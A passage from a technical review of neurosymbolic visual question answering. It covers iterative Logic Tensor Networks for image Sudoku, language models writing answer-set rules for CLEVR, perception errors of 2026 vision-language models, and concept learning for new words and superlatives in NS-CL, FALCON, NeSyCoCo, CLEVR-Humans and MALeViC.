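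They started from Logic Tensor Networks, which resemble LEFT in that small networks score whether a predicate holds and soft logic combines the scores. The "and" is stricter than LEFT's. It scores a and b as max(0, a + b − 1), so two statements with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.7, where LEFT's rule would give 0.8. The tasks were number puzzles such as Sudoku, given as images.

The baseline system maps the image to the finished puzzle in a single step. Their own version, the iterative Logic Tensor Network, keeps a table with a probability for every possible digit in every cell and improves it over several rounds. In each round it:

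1. measures how badly the table breaks the rules of the puzzle;
2. adjusts the probabilities to break them less;
3. moves towards a definite digit in each cell, and passes the result to the next round.

Training compares the table with the correct solution after every round and gives later rounds slightly more weight:

L = Σₜ γ^(T−t) × CrossEntropy(P⁽ᵗ⁾, Y)

P⁽ᵗ⁾ is the table after round t, Y is the solution, T is the number of rounds and γ is 0.98. A network that learns when to stop lets the system take more rounds on harder puzzles.

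Both systems reached about 95% accuracy at recognising the digits they had trained on. They differed a great deal on new puzzles:

| What was new | Training | Test | Baseline | Iterative version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | clues from some digits, such as 0–4 | clues from the others, such as 5–9 | 4 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Relations | all digits in a group must differ | arithmetic rules as well, as in KenKen | 22% | 52% |
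| Longer chains of rules | puzzles that need simple strategies | hard puzzles that need many steps | 4% | 36% |

The result for new digits is odd because neither system could identify them. Shahid and Rothe explain that the iterative version still placed different digits in different regions of its internal space. It could therefore detect that two cells held different digits, which is what Sudoku's rule requires, without identifying the digits.

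Training on reasoning alone did not work well either. A version that received the puzzles as ready-made symbols scored 0.45 on satisfying the rules, compared with 0.76 for the full system, and solved eight fewer puzzles out of 50 on average. Shahid and Rothe suggest that learning from uncertain perception made the reasoning more robust.

They conclude that reasoning needs its own training objective. The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, because their "grounding-only" baseline, which trains on finished solutions rather than only learning to recognise digits, lacks both the repeated rounds and the training signal for each round. Either difference could explain the gap. In the test with new relations, the experimenters also added the arithmetic rules to the iterative system's knowledge at test time, much as LEFT receives its logic from outside.

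The two studies are fairly consistent. LEFT's concepts transferred to new tasks when a program and a fixed executor determined how to use them, while the baseline in the puzzle study had learned to recognise symbols but had no procedure for working with them. The iterative system did much better than the baseline but still failed on most of the hard puzzles.

### Language models that write the rules

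Recent work has weakened one objection to LEFT, that people must write the logic by hand. Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026), in *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, began with 72 hand-written rules that answer CLEVR questions from a list of the objects in the scene. The rules are in answer-set programming, a logic language whose solver works out what follows from a set of facts and rules. The researchers deleted every rule for one operator, such as "count", and asked a language model to replace them, giving it at most ten questions with their answers. They tested each proposal with the solver, returned any errors to the model, and kept a new rule only if the program still answered the earlier examples correctly.

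Gemini 3 Pro restored all nine of the CLEVR operators and concepts tested, with 100% accuracy on held-out questions. GPT-4o did the same for eight and reached 94.4% on the ninth, "unique". LLaMA 3, a smaller model, produced no useful rules for four of the nine. Language models could also define operators new to the system. For photographs, GPT-4o wrote correct rules for counting objects of a class and for finding an object with no relations to any other, and reached about 97% on "in between", which relates three objects.

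Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026), in *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, went further by having the language model write all the rules from scratch, with 100 training examples, access to the solver and a one-hour limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored 100% on CLEVR. On GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, they scored between 92.8% and 98.8%, compared with 77.5% for an existing hand-written set of rules. GPT-5 scored 98.7% on CLEVR but only 41.8% on GQA, and an open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored zero on both.

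These language models supply in minutes what module networks struggled to learn from images and answers, but this is a different kind of transfer. "Count" was new to the rule set, but the language model had already learned about counting from its training text. Both studies also used the datasets' correct scene descriptions and question programs, so they show that language models can write an executor. They do not test whether the whole system can detect the objects or parse the question.

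### Newer vision-language models on LEFT's tasks

OpenFlamingo was a weak baseline even for 2023. *NePTune* tested newer open models, with roughly seven to nine billion parameters, on the three tasks. These models received the image and the question and answered directly. The NePTune system instead has a language model write a Python program and uses a vision-language model in place of LEFT's trained concept networks. To score "blue", it draws a red box around an object, asks the vision-language model whether the object in the box is blue, and uses the probability of a "yes" answer as the score. It combines these scores with soft rules much like LEFT's.

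| System | Trained on CLEVR | Referring | Puzzles | Matrix problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeSyCoCo, ground-truth programs | yes | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| NeSyCoCo, written programs | yes | 94% | 94% | 74% |
| Qwen2-VL | no | 21% | 43% | 53% |
| InternVL2.5 | no | 27% | 52% | 47% |
| Ovis1.6 | no | 4% | 47% | 49% |
| NePTune, ground-truth programs | no | 99% | 65% | 99% |
| NePTune, written programs | no | 91% | 60% | 80% |

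The same comparison lists LEFT at 85% on the puzzles, ten points above the figure that Hsu and colleagues reported.

The puzzles and matrix problems are yes/no questions ("Can you find …?"), so the vision-language models' scores of around 50% look like guessing. Yet NePTune gets its concept scores from one such model, InternVL2.5, which reached 27% on the referring task by itself and 91% when a program combined its judgements. The model could evidently apply the concepts singly, but could not reliably apply several at once.

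The puzzles remained difficult for NePTune even with correct programs. In a separate test of single concepts on CLEVR scenes, InternVL2.5 scored about 97 out of 100 on attributes but about 90 on spatial relations. If it judged each relation correctly nine times in ten, it would get all three relations in a puzzle right about 73% of the time. LEFT's networks did better here, presumably because they had trained on CLEVR's relations.

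### Perception errors in the models of 2026

The strongest models of late 2026 are far ahead of these. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, more than half of which include images. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, with GPT-6.2 Astra the best at 97.8%.

A language model sorted the remaining errors by cause and attributed 73% of them to misreading an image. The largest groups were mistakes about position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%), and more than half of the counting errors were near misses, such as being off by one. CLEVR questions also often involve position and number.

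The 73% may partly reflect how the benchmark was built and how the errors were sorted. The benchmark contains many image questions, and its designers kept only starting questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The model that sorted the errors was also one of the models tested, although a second model gave almost the same share (72%).

A comparison within the benchmark also supports this. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and estimated how often a model would get all four right on four tries each. When they reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, this score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. Extra reasoning helps little if the model has misread the picture. By contrast, people made more mistakes on logic than on images.

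Results from other 2026 benchmarks agree to varying degrees. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to things the image only implies, such as a hidden quantity, and 5% to abstract reasoning. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses, including in counting, on 2,876 visual questions that people answer easily. The lowest scores come from *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), whose 85 problems require a systematic search of the image, such as counting separate regions. In July, GPT-5.5 solved nine of them and Claude Fable 5 solved three, while people averaged 96.1%. Both models now have successors.

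None of these benchmarks repeats LEFT's three tasks, so they can't show how a current frontier model would do on them. They do suggest that the main source of errors has changed since 2023. Most of LEFT's errors came from the programs GPT-3.5 wrote, and very few came from LEFT's concept networks, which were trained on hundreds of thousands of CLEVR questions. Today's general models can write the program, or reason without one, but are less dependable on the simple judgements the program needs.

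Separating perception from reasoning can still help. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025) gave models 20 CLEVR-style images, half of which followed a hidden rule, and asked them to sort new images by the same rule. Five open vision-language models scored 46% to 50%, no better than guessing. When the same models only described the objects in each image, and an ordinary search procedure looked for a logical program that fitted the examples, scores rose to between 66% and 86%. GPT-5 gained less, scoring 65.0% with extended reasoning alone and 68.3% with program search and no extended reasoning, in single runs. However, the program search used less than a tenth as many tokens (the units of text a model processes).

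Perception also limited this method. The hidden rules depended on size, but InternVL3 often left size out of its descriptions, even though it could distinguish small objects from large ones. When Wüst and colleagues added functions to query each object's size relative to the others, accuracy with one InternVL3 model rose to 96%.

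## New words for colours, shapes and relations: NS-CL and CLEVR-SYN

LEFT's new tasks used only words it had already learned from CLEVR. If a question mentions an orange cube, however, a system with one module per word has no module for "orange". It can create one, as LEFT does whenever a program contains an unfamiliar name, but the new module starts with random weights. Its scores are therefore arbitrary, and the system can't answer reliably even if the program is correct.

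A new word may name a new concept or one the system already has. A system that has never seen a purple object needs to see some before it can learn "purple", but one that can recognise spheres only needs to connect "ball" to that concept. Researchers have tried learning new concepts from a few examples, sharing one network among all words, and building unfamiliar functions from a description of their parts.

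### A vector for each concept

Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, introduced a system known as NS-CL that splits the work of a module in two. Each kind of property, such as colour or shape, has its own small network. Each concept, such as red or cube, is only a vector (a list of numbers). To decide whether an object is a cube, NS-CL works as follows:

1. An object detector finds the objects in the image, and an image network turns each one into a list of features.
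2. The shape network, written ShapeOf, converts an object's features into a vector that should describe only its shape.
3. The system measures the cosine similarity between this vector and the vector for "cube". Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. The sigmoid function σ turns the similarity into a probability.

P(object i is a cube) = σ((⟨ShapeOf(oᵢ), v_cube⟩ − γ) / τ)

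Here oᵢ is the object's features and v_cube is the concept's vector. The probability is one half when the similarity equals γ, and τ sets how steeply the probability rises with similarity. *FALCON* (Mei, Mao and colleagues, 2022) later used a version of this formula with γ = 0.2 and τ = 0.1. With those values, a similarity of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.95 and a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.27.

NS-CL has to learn that red is a colour. Each concept also has a set of weights, one per property, and the full formula takes a weighted sum of the comparisons for all the properties. Training should put nearly all of the weight for "red" on colour.

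The rest of the system, like the later LEFT, uses a fixed executor and soft scores. NS-CL learned from questions and answers without any ground-truth programs, starting with short questions about scenes of up to three objects. It reached 98.9% accuracy on CLEVR with less than a tenth of the training images.

Adding a colour to this system should take little more than one new vector. The colour network has already learned from the other colours which features matter, so it should need only a few purple objects to learn a vector for "purple".

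### Learning "purple" from 100 images

Mao and colleagues tested this by training NS-CL on CLEVR images with no purple objects. They then fine-tuned it on 100 images with purple objects and tested it on questions about other images with purple objects. NS-CL got 93.9% right. After the same training, the tensor-passing modules of Johnson and colleagues got 89.3%, and the attention-map modules of Mascharka and colleagues got 87.8%.

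NS-CL therefore made about half as many errors as the two module networks, though those networks also adapted fairly well. The experiment is a loose test of the idea, because fine-tuning could change the whole system and not just the vector for "purple". The program generator had also trained on all of CLEVR, so the word was new only to the part that processes images. The test included questions about both purple and other objects, but only in scenes with something purple. It therefore can't show whether NS-CL got worse on the kind of scenes it was first trained on, as Johnson and colleagues' modules did after fine-tuning on CoGenT.

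A second experiment gives clearer evidence that the main difficulty is training the property networks. When NS-CL learned everything from CoGenT's familiar split, it judged shape by colour, as other systems did. Mao and colleagues then froze pretrained property networks and used the familiar split to learn only the concept vectors and the program generator. NS-CL scored 98.8% on the familiar split and 98.9% on the swapped one. These figures aren't comparable with other systems' CoGenT scores, because the pretrained networks had presumably seen cubes and cylinders in every colour. But they suggest that once a network can separate shape from colour, it can learn the word "cube" even from badly biased examples.

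### One example and a sentence

People can often learn a word from a single example, and FALCON is designed to do the same. It represents each object as a point in a high-dimensional space and each concept as a box in that space. It classifies an object as red if its point lies inside the box for "red". One box can also lie inside another, which suits concepts such as a bird species within a family.

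To teach FALCON the word "red", Mei and colleagues give it an image and a sentence such as "the object left of the yellow cube is red". A program built from known concepts finds the object. A network then proposes several boxes for the new concept, and the system keeps the one that best fits the example. The network trains beforehand on known concepts treated as new, while their boxes stay fixed.

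FALCON can also use a second sentence that relates the new concept to others, such as "red is a kind of colour". The table shows accuracy on CLEVR questions about the new concepts, averaged over four ways of choosing which concepts to hold out.

| System | Example only | Example and second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| MAC (end-to-end) | 61.8% | 62.1% |
| NS-CL with a network for related concepts | 65.0% | 84.1% |
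| FALCON | 68.5% | 88.4% |

The second sentence adds about 20 points because one example is almost always ambiguous. If the object is a red metal cube, the new word could refer to its colour, material or shape. MAC gets the same sentence but barely improves. FALCON performed just as well (88.3%) when every example of one new concept was also an example of a second new concept, so the images alone were not enough to distinguish them.

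On photographs of birds, FALCON was also less accurate when it started with fewer known concepts, scoring 76.3% with 130 and 81.3% with 211. On the more varied photographs of GQA, FALCON scored 56.0% and MAC 55.0% on questions about whether an object fits a new concept, neither far above guessing.

### One network for all words

NS-CL and FALCON still need to see an example of every new concept. NeSyCoCo, the modified version of LEFT by Kamali and colleagues, can score a word it has never seen in training, because all its concepts share one network:

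score = σ(F(object features ‖ word vector))

F is the shared network and ‖ joins two lists of numbers end to end. For a relation such as "left", the first list holds the features of a pair of objects. The word vector comes from GloVe, a published set of 300-number vectors computed from which words often occur near each other in a large body of text. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors.

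If a program contains huge(x), the system looks up the vector for "huge" and runs the same network as for any other word. This vector is close to the one for "large", so the scores should be similar. NeSyCoCo learns nothing about "huge" from images. It relies on words used similarly in text also describing similar appearances, and on the network responding smoothly to word vectors it was not trained on. Neither is guaranteed, especially since CLEVR provides only about two dozen concept names for training.

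### Combining scores on one scale

NeSyCoCo also changes how scores combine. LEFT's raw scores have no fixed range, and Kamali and colleagues found that the range varies considerably between concepts. LEFT's "and" keeps only the smaller score, so a concept with generally low scores tends to decide the result.

Suppose two objects both score 1 for "rubber", while one scores 5 for "red" and the other 1.5. LEFT takes the minimum, so both objects score 1 for "red and rubber". NeSyCoCo first puts every score through the sigmoid, which gives 0.73 for "rubber" and 0.99 and 0.82 for "red". It then multiplies the scores, giving 0.73 for the first object and 0.60 for the second, so the difference in their "red" scores affects the result. With multiplication, training can also adjust both concepts after a wrong answer, whereas with the minimum it adjusts only one.

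NeSyCoCo also changes the rule for iota, the operator for "the", replacing softmax with a rescaling that sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. If three objects have raw scores of 5, 4 and −3 for "sphere", LEFT gives them weights of 0.73, 0.27 and almost zero, although the first two are both very probably spheres. NeSyCoCo gives them 1, 0.99 and 0. Like softmax, this rule always picks out something, even in a scene without a sphere.

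Kamali and colleagues measured the effect of each change on ReaSCAN, a dataset of instructions for an agent in a simple grid world. They tested only whether the system could find the object an instruction refers to. The seven test sets contain combinations missing from training, such as mentions of a red square or instructions with three relative clauses.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
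| LEFT | 92.3% |
| With the question's grammatical structure in the language model's prompt | 92.5% |
| With the new rules for combining scores as well | 96.5% |
| With word vectors as well (full NeSyCoCo) | 97.5% |

The new rules account for most of the gain. They helped most on red squares, raising accuracy from 80.3% to 91.7%. Word vectors added only one point, which is unsurprising because ReaSCAN mostly tests new combinations of familiar words. The full system still had trouble with size words.

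### CLEVR-SYN: similar words in place of known ones

Kamali and colleagues built CLEVR-SYN from CLEVR's validation questions to test new words directly. They listed a similar word or phrase for each of 15 CLEVR concepts, such as "huge" for "large", and substituted these for the originals in the programs. The easy version replaces one concept per program, the medium version replaces up to three, and the hard version replaces every listed concept. LEFT and NeSyCoCo were trained only on the original programs.

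| System | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEFT | 81.9% | 64.8% | 49.5% |
| NeSyCoCo | 92.1% | 81.2% | 73.4% |

Both systems score above 99% on the original versions of these questions. LEFT's 49.5% on the hard version doesn't show transfer, because its networks for the new words are untrained. It can still answer some questions correctly because many CLEVR questions have only two possible answers and the list doesn't change some concepts, including green, cylinder and behind. NeSyCoCo clearly does better, but it still gets about a quarter of the hard questions wrong.

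CLEVR-SYN puts the new words only in the programs, so the language model never has to interpret a question about a "huge ball". In practice, some synonyms never reach the concept networks. CLEVR's questions call some spheres balls, for example, and the ground-truth programs turn both words into "sphere". A language model with a list of the trained concepts could probably do the same for "huge". CLEVR-SYN measures what happens when the program generator passes the new word on unchanged.

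### Which words transfer

Results differ greatly between words, which the averages don't show. Kamali and colleagues correlated NeSyCoCo's scores for each trained concept with its scores for the replacement word on the same objects. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Trained concept | Replacement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
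| left | left_of | 1.00 |
| front | front_of | 0.98 |
| large | huge | 0.97 |
| small | little | 0.91 |
| same_color | matching_color | 0.86 |
| same_material | identical_material | 0.75 |
| metal | metallic | 0.69 |
| rubber | elastic | 0.68 |
| same_shape | congruent_shape | 0.66 |
| blue | azure | 0.55 |
| brown | chocolate | 0.20 |
| red | burgundy | 0.15 |
| cube | box | 0.06 |
| yellow | mustard | 0.05 |
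| sphere | ball | −0.02 |

"Huge" behaves almost exactly like "large", "burgundy" hardly resembles "red", and "ball" is unrelated to "sphere". Kamali and colleagues count nine of the 15 replacements as successes because their correlations exceed 0.6. But six of those nine repeat all or part of the original word, like "left_of", or are a close form of it, like "metallic". Of the nine replacements that are entirely different words, only "huge", "little" and "elastic" exceed 0.6. The middling correlations are also uncertain, since only four of the 15 have a p-value below 0.05.

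The closer two words' vectors were, the better their scores agreed, and transfer was generally good when the vectors' cosine similarity was above 0.4. "Ball" probably fails because texts about balls are mostly about games, while texts about spheres are often about geometry. Colours are also difficult because "red" and "blue" occur in much the same contexts, so the vector for "burgundy" may be near several colour words without being clearly closest to "red".

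The choice of word vectors also makes a large difference to accuracy on new words. NeSyCoCo scored 99.7% on ordinary CLEVR questions with every kind of vector Kamali and colleagues tried. On the easy version of CLEVR-SYN, it scored 92.1% with GloVe vectors, 84.7% with vectors from the language model RoBERTa, and 80.7% with vectors from the software library spaCy. The spaCy score is slightly below LEFT's 81.9%, so a shared network does no better than an untrained module unless its word vectors suit the task.

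Another way to deal with "ball" is to tell the system what it means. Han, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Concept-Metaconcept Learning*, trained a model related to NS-CL on questions about images and questions about words, such as whether two words are synonyms. A small network answers the word questions from the two concepts' vectors, using how strongly each concept implies the other and how much they overlap. If the training data says that "ball" and "sphere" are synonyms, training moves the vector for "ball" so that it implies and overlaps with "sphere", and the executor can then use it on images.

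This system answered 94.1% of CLEVR questions about new words correctly without any images labelled with those words, where guessing scores 50%. On GQA it scored 50.5%. The GQA experiment used 584 concepts against CLEVR's 22, and photographs vary far more, so the vectors of the known concepts were probably much less accurate, and even a correct definition is of little use if the system cannot reliably recognise the concept it refers to.

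### Recipes for unseen functions

NS-CL and NeSyCoCo can handle new concepts, but their operators are hand-written, so they have no rule for a new kind of step in a program. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2019) tried to make modules handle new functions as well in *Meta Module Network for Compositional Visual Reasoning*.

The system uses a single network, the meta module, for every step. The meta module receives a recipe, a short list of keys and values describing the function. The recipe for finding pink things is "function: filter; type: colour; attribute: pink". The recipes for "check the size" and "check the shape" differ in only one entry, whereas a network with separate modules would treat the two functions as unrelated.

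The meta module turns the recipe into a vector and uses it in two rounds of attention, each of which takes a weighted average of its inputs. In the first round, the recipe vector determines the weights on the outputs of earlier steps. In the second, the result determines the weights on the regions of the image. With K keys that can each take N values, recipes can describe up to N^K functions without making the network larger.

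Training also supervises each step. Fixed rules run the program on the correct scene graph to find the region that each step should pick out, and the loss penalises the module for looking elsewhere:

L = −log p(answer) + η Σᵢ KL(tᵢ ‖ sᵢ)

The distribution tᵢ marks the correct region at step i, sᵢ is the distribution the module predicts, and KL measures how much the two differ. The weight η sets how much this difference counts. Raising η from 0 to 0.5 improved accuracy on GQA from 58.1% to 60.4%.

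To test the meta module on unseen functions, Chen and colleagues removed every training question that used any of four of GQA's 48 functions. The table compares this meta module with one trained on all the questions and with a standard module network, whose module for the missing function has random weights.

| Missing function | Standard module network | Meta module, function unseen | Meta module, fully trained |
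|---|---|---|---|
| verify_shape (does it have this shape?) | 50% | 61% | 74% |
| filter_location (keep things in this location) | 50% | 77% | 86% |
| choose_name (which of two names fits?) | 50% | 62% | 79% |
| relate_name (find a named thing by its relation) | 5% | 23% | 49% |

The meta module does better than chance on all four functions. It closes three quarters of the gap between an untrained module and full training on filter_location, but less than half of it on the other three. The relation is the hardest function even with full training, and Chen and colleagues found that their system also got relation steps wrong most often on ordinary questions.

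Recipes turn an unseen function into a new combination of known parts. A network trained on verify_size and filter_shape has learned both "verify" and "shape", the only parts it needs for verify_shape. Recipes help less when an operator can't be described in familiar keys, as with a question about the odd one out. The test did not include new words, but the system represents its recipes with GloVe vectors, so it could in principle handle "burgundy" much as NeSyCoCo does.

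### Concepts without a fixed list

More recent systems get their concepts from models pretrained on very large collections of images and text. *NePTune*, which shares two authors with NeSyCoCo, describes NeSyCoCo as limited to concepts similar to those it trained on. NePTune avoids this limit by querying a vision-language model about each concept in ordinary words. Whether a program contains "burgundy" or "ball" makes little difference to the method, since the model was trained on many pictures described with each word.

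This approach has drawbacks. NePTune needs a separate score for every object and, for a relation, every pair of objects, so a relation among ten objects takes about a hundred scores. Relations such as "same colour" and "same shape" were among the hardest for it. On CLEVR questions that compare two objects' attributes, NePTune scored 91.9%, while the same vision-language model answering the questions directly scored 98.6%. Results also depend on the vision-language model. With Qwen2-VL in place of InternVL2.5, breaking questions into programs lowered accuracy on CLEVR from 93.6% to 82.6%.

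Programs helped far more with unfamiliar images. On Ref-GTA, a set of scenes from a video game, InternVL2.5 found the object matching a description 7.0% of the time alone and 69.7% of the time within NePTune. NePTune can also learn from examples, as NS-CL did with "purple". Fine-tuning a much smaller version of InternVL2.5 on 1,000 examples through NePTune's programs raised its accuracy from 34.9% to 69.9%. Fine-tuning the small model directly on the task gave 32.6%.

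A detector that accepts any phrase has the opposite risk from an untrained module, because it may return its closest match even when nothing in the image fits the phrase. *VIRO* (2026) describes a system that builds its program steps from such detectors and adds a check to those steps. If the check rejects every candidate, the program stops and returns no object.

*Distilling Neuro-Symbolic Programs into 3D Multi-modal LLMs* (Mo and Liu, 2026) goes further and has a language model carry out the steps itself. Earlier systems for 3D scans of rooms had one network per concept, so they could not handle a phrase like "cozy chair". The paper's system, APEIRIA, first learns to recognise objects from such scans. It then trains on 144,000 worked examples made from programs, each listing in words the objects that pass each step and their positions. Finally, it trains on freer descriptions by reinforcement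 learning, with a reward that depends only on the outcome.

APEIRIA beat earlier program-based systems for 3D scenes and matched the best end-to-end ones. But it writes out its steps as text instead of running them through a fixed executor, so its final answer is not guaranteed to follow from them.

These systems leave open how a learned concept should change. In their review *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025) note that many concept learners can only add new concepts on top of old ones, and that revising an old concept remains a significant challenge. A system that had learned from CoGenT that cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow would need to revise its concept of a cube when it saw a red one.

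## Superlatives and size words: CLEVR-Humans and MALeViC

Each word in CLEVR-SYN names a property of one object or a relation between two. Whether an object is the "largest" depends instead on the comparison class, the set of objects that the speaker has in mind, so no network can tell from that object alone. A system that represents words as vectors would probably still treat "largest" much like "large". Finding "the largest cube" takes two steps that finding "the red cube" doesn't: collecting the cubes, then choosing the one with the greatest size.

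Pezzelle and Fernández (2019), in *Is the Red Square Big?*, explain why even plain "big" behaves differently from "red". A red square is also a red object, because "red" means the same thing whatever noun follows it. But Phobos is a big moon of Mars and a small body in the Solar System. CLEVR avoids the problem by giving every object one of two fixed sizes, and its programs treat "large" as a label like "red".

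The order of the steps also matters for superlatives. The largest of the small cubes can be a different object from the largest cube, which may not be small. Finding the red things and finding the cubes gives the same result in either order.

### The largest of the small cubes

Suppose a scene contains four cubes and a sphere, all of different sizes, and a system like LEFT has networks for "small", "large" and "cube". The scores below are invented. A positive score means the object probably fits the description, and "and" takes the smallest of the scores it combines.

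| | Cube A | Cube B | Cube C | Cube D | Sphere E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual size | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| small | 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −5 |
| large | −4 | −3 | −2 | 1 | 5 |
| cube | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| small and cube and large | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −5 |
| small and cube | 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −5 |

The right answer is C. If the program treats "largest" as "large", no object gets a positive score, because nothing is clearly both small and large. D has the highest score, −1 (a probability of 0.27), even though it isn't small. LEFT's operator for "the" would give D a weight of 0.64 and C only 0.23. Multiplying probabilities, as NeSyCoCo does, also favours D. Both rules give higher scores to objects near the border between small and large, whichever side they are on.

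Ranking works better, and it doesn't use the "large" network. In the last row, the small cubes are A, B and C. C is the largest of them, with size 4, so it is the answer.

The table shows what some related phrases require of a program, and whether CLEVR's operators can supply it.

| Phrase | What the program must do | With CLEVR's operators |
|---|---|---|
| the large cube | find the cubes, keep those labelled "large" | yes |
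| the cube larger than the sphere | compare each cube's size with the sphere's | no; CLEVR tests sizes only for equality |
| the largest cube | rank the cubes by size and keep the first | no, though "the large cube" gives the same answer if exactly one cube is large |
| a cube that is big for a cube | work out a threshold from the cubes' sizes | no |
| the rightmost cube | find the cube with no other cube to its right | no; "right of" starts from one object already identified |

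CLEVR's "greater than" and "less than" functions compare two counts rather than object sizes. Its images are also poorly suited to testing "largest", because all the small cubes in a scene are the same size.

LEFT's logical notation is more flexible. It has no operator that picks a maximum, but it can define one by saying that nothing in the class is larger:

iota(x, small(x) and cube(x) and not exists(y, small(y) and cube(y) and larger(y, x)))

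If a "larger" network gave scores of at least 2 for true cases and at most −2 for false ones, C would score 1 in this example and every other object would score below zero. But no CLEVR question uses the relation "larger than", so LEFT cannot learn it from CLEVR. "Rightmost" would need only "right of", which LEFT has learned. A concept trained on CLEVR can therefore support some superlatives if the program generator finds the longer formula.

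### Questions that people wrote

In 2017, Johnson and colleagues collected CLEVR-Humans to test whether a system trained on generated questions could answer people's questions about the same kind of images. They asked crowd workers for questions that would be "hard for a smart robot to answer", showed them CLEVR questions as examples, and allowed only answers that CLEVR uses. Three other workers then answered each question, and the researchers dropped any question that most of these workers got wrong. This left 17,817 questions for training, 7,202 for validation and 7,145 for testing, with one question per image.

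Some CLEVR-Humans questions only reword CLEVR's, while others need skills that CLEVR doesn't cover. The dataset page by Johnson and colleagues includes "What color is the object partially blocked by the purple cylinder?" and "How many objects are not purple and not metallic?" CLEVR has no operator for "not". A program could replace "not metallic" with "rubber", but "not purple" would need a union of the other seven colours.

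The system was the tensor-passing module network, with a program generator first trained on 18,000 CLEVR programs. Johnson and colleagues fine-tuned only the generator on the human questions because they had too little data to retrain the modules. They supplied answers but no programs, and initialised each unfamiliar word with a random vector.

| Model | Trained on CLEVR only | After fine-tuning on people's questions |
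|---|---|---|
| Question only, no image | 27.5% | 36.5% |
| Best conventional network | 50.4% | 57.6% |
| Module network | 54.0% | 66.6% |

The module network gained 12.6 points and the conventional network 7.2. The modules did not change, so the module network's whole gain came from connecting new words to old modules and arranging those modules in new ways. This is fairly strong evidence that the modules were reusable. But the module network still answered only two thirds of the questions correctly, compared with 95.4% of CLEVR's own questions.

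The programs that Johnson and colleagues published show how the generator coped:

- "Is there a blue box in the items?" became a search for a blue cube, so the generator had learned to send "box" to the cube module. It also sent "block" to the same module.
- "What shape object is farthest right?" became a query for the shape of the object to the right of the blue cylinder. The answer, cylinder, was correct.
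- A question asking for the size of the "rightmost" of two items that match in colour, material and shape became a count of the cubes made of the same material as a cylinder. The system answered "0", and the correct answer was "large".

In the question about the object farthest right, the generator used a blue cylinder as a landmark, although the question does not mention one. This gives the correct answer only if the object beyond the cylinder happens to be the rightmost one or has the same shape. The generator never sees the image, so it can't have chosen the landmark to suit the scene. In the question about the two matching items, it could not produce a program that returned a size. "Box" was a new name for a concept the system already had, while "rightmost" called for an operation that none of its modules performed, and fine-tuning the generator could only hide the gap.

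### Later scores on CLEVR-Humans

The next table collects later results. The source matters because the two figures for LEFT differ a good deal.

| System | Type | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NS-VQA | program run by exact rules | 67.8% | Hsu and colleagues |
| LEFT, all questions | program with soft logic | 69.8% | Hsu and colleagues |
| LEFT, questions whose program ran | program with soft logic | 78.8% | Hsu and colleagues |
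| LEFT | program with soft logic | 56.7% | *NePTune* |
| NeSyCoCo | program with soft logic | 56.1% | *NePTune* |
| MDETR | end-to-end | 81.7% | both |
| ViperGPT | Python program | 31.1% | *NePTune* |
| Qwen2-VL | end-to-end | 84.1% | *NePTune* |
| InternVL2.5 | end-to-end | 86.0% | *NePTune* |
| NePTune | Python program with soft logic | 87.7% | *NePTune* |

Over all questions, LEFT scores only three points higher than the 2017 module network. The two scores Hsu and colleagues report for LEFT imply that about 89% of its programs ran, and it got no credit for the rest. Hsu and colleagues suggest that MDETR did better because it can recognise that "front" and "in front of" are similar, while LEFT learns each concept separately. In the *NePTune* experiments, many of LEFT's programs failed to run, which probably explains much of its lower score there.

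NePTune and the general vision-language models had no training on CLEVR. An experiment that added NePTune's parts one at a time suggests what the older systems lacked. Logical programs with concepts trained on CLEVR scored 56.1%. Replacing those concepts with judgements from InternVL2.5 raised this to 68.5%, and allowing ordinary Python, with its loops, conditions and variables, raised it to 87.7%. This fits Johnson and colleagues' 2017 suggestion to add loops and conditions. But language models also make fewer errors writing Python than writing logic, so some of the last 19 points must come from more programs running successfully.

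These published scores don't measure superlatives separately. They are averages over all of CLEVR-Humans, which also tests new names, negation, reflections, hidden objects and words like "all", so a system could improve by ten points without getting any better at "rightmost". To measure size words on their own, researchers needed a dataset built for the purpose.

### MALeViC: when does an object count as big?

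Pezzelle and Fernández built the MALeViC dataset (Modeling Adjectives Leveraging Visual Contexts) from pictures of five to nine flat shapes on a black background. The shapes are circles, rectangles, squares and triangles in five colours and ten sizes. A model is given a picture and a sentence such as "The red square is a big square", and must classify the sentence as true or false. Half the sentences are false, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

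The sentences need a rule for what counts as big. Pezzelle and Fernández took theirs from an earlier experiment on how people use the word "tall". An object is big if its size is above a threshold T, which depends on the largest and smallest objects in the comparison class:

T = Max − k × (Max − Min)

A k of 0.29 best fitted people's judgements, so "big" covers roughly the top 29% of the range of sizes and everything else counts as small. Because people don't agree exactly, the dataset varies k a little from picture to picture.

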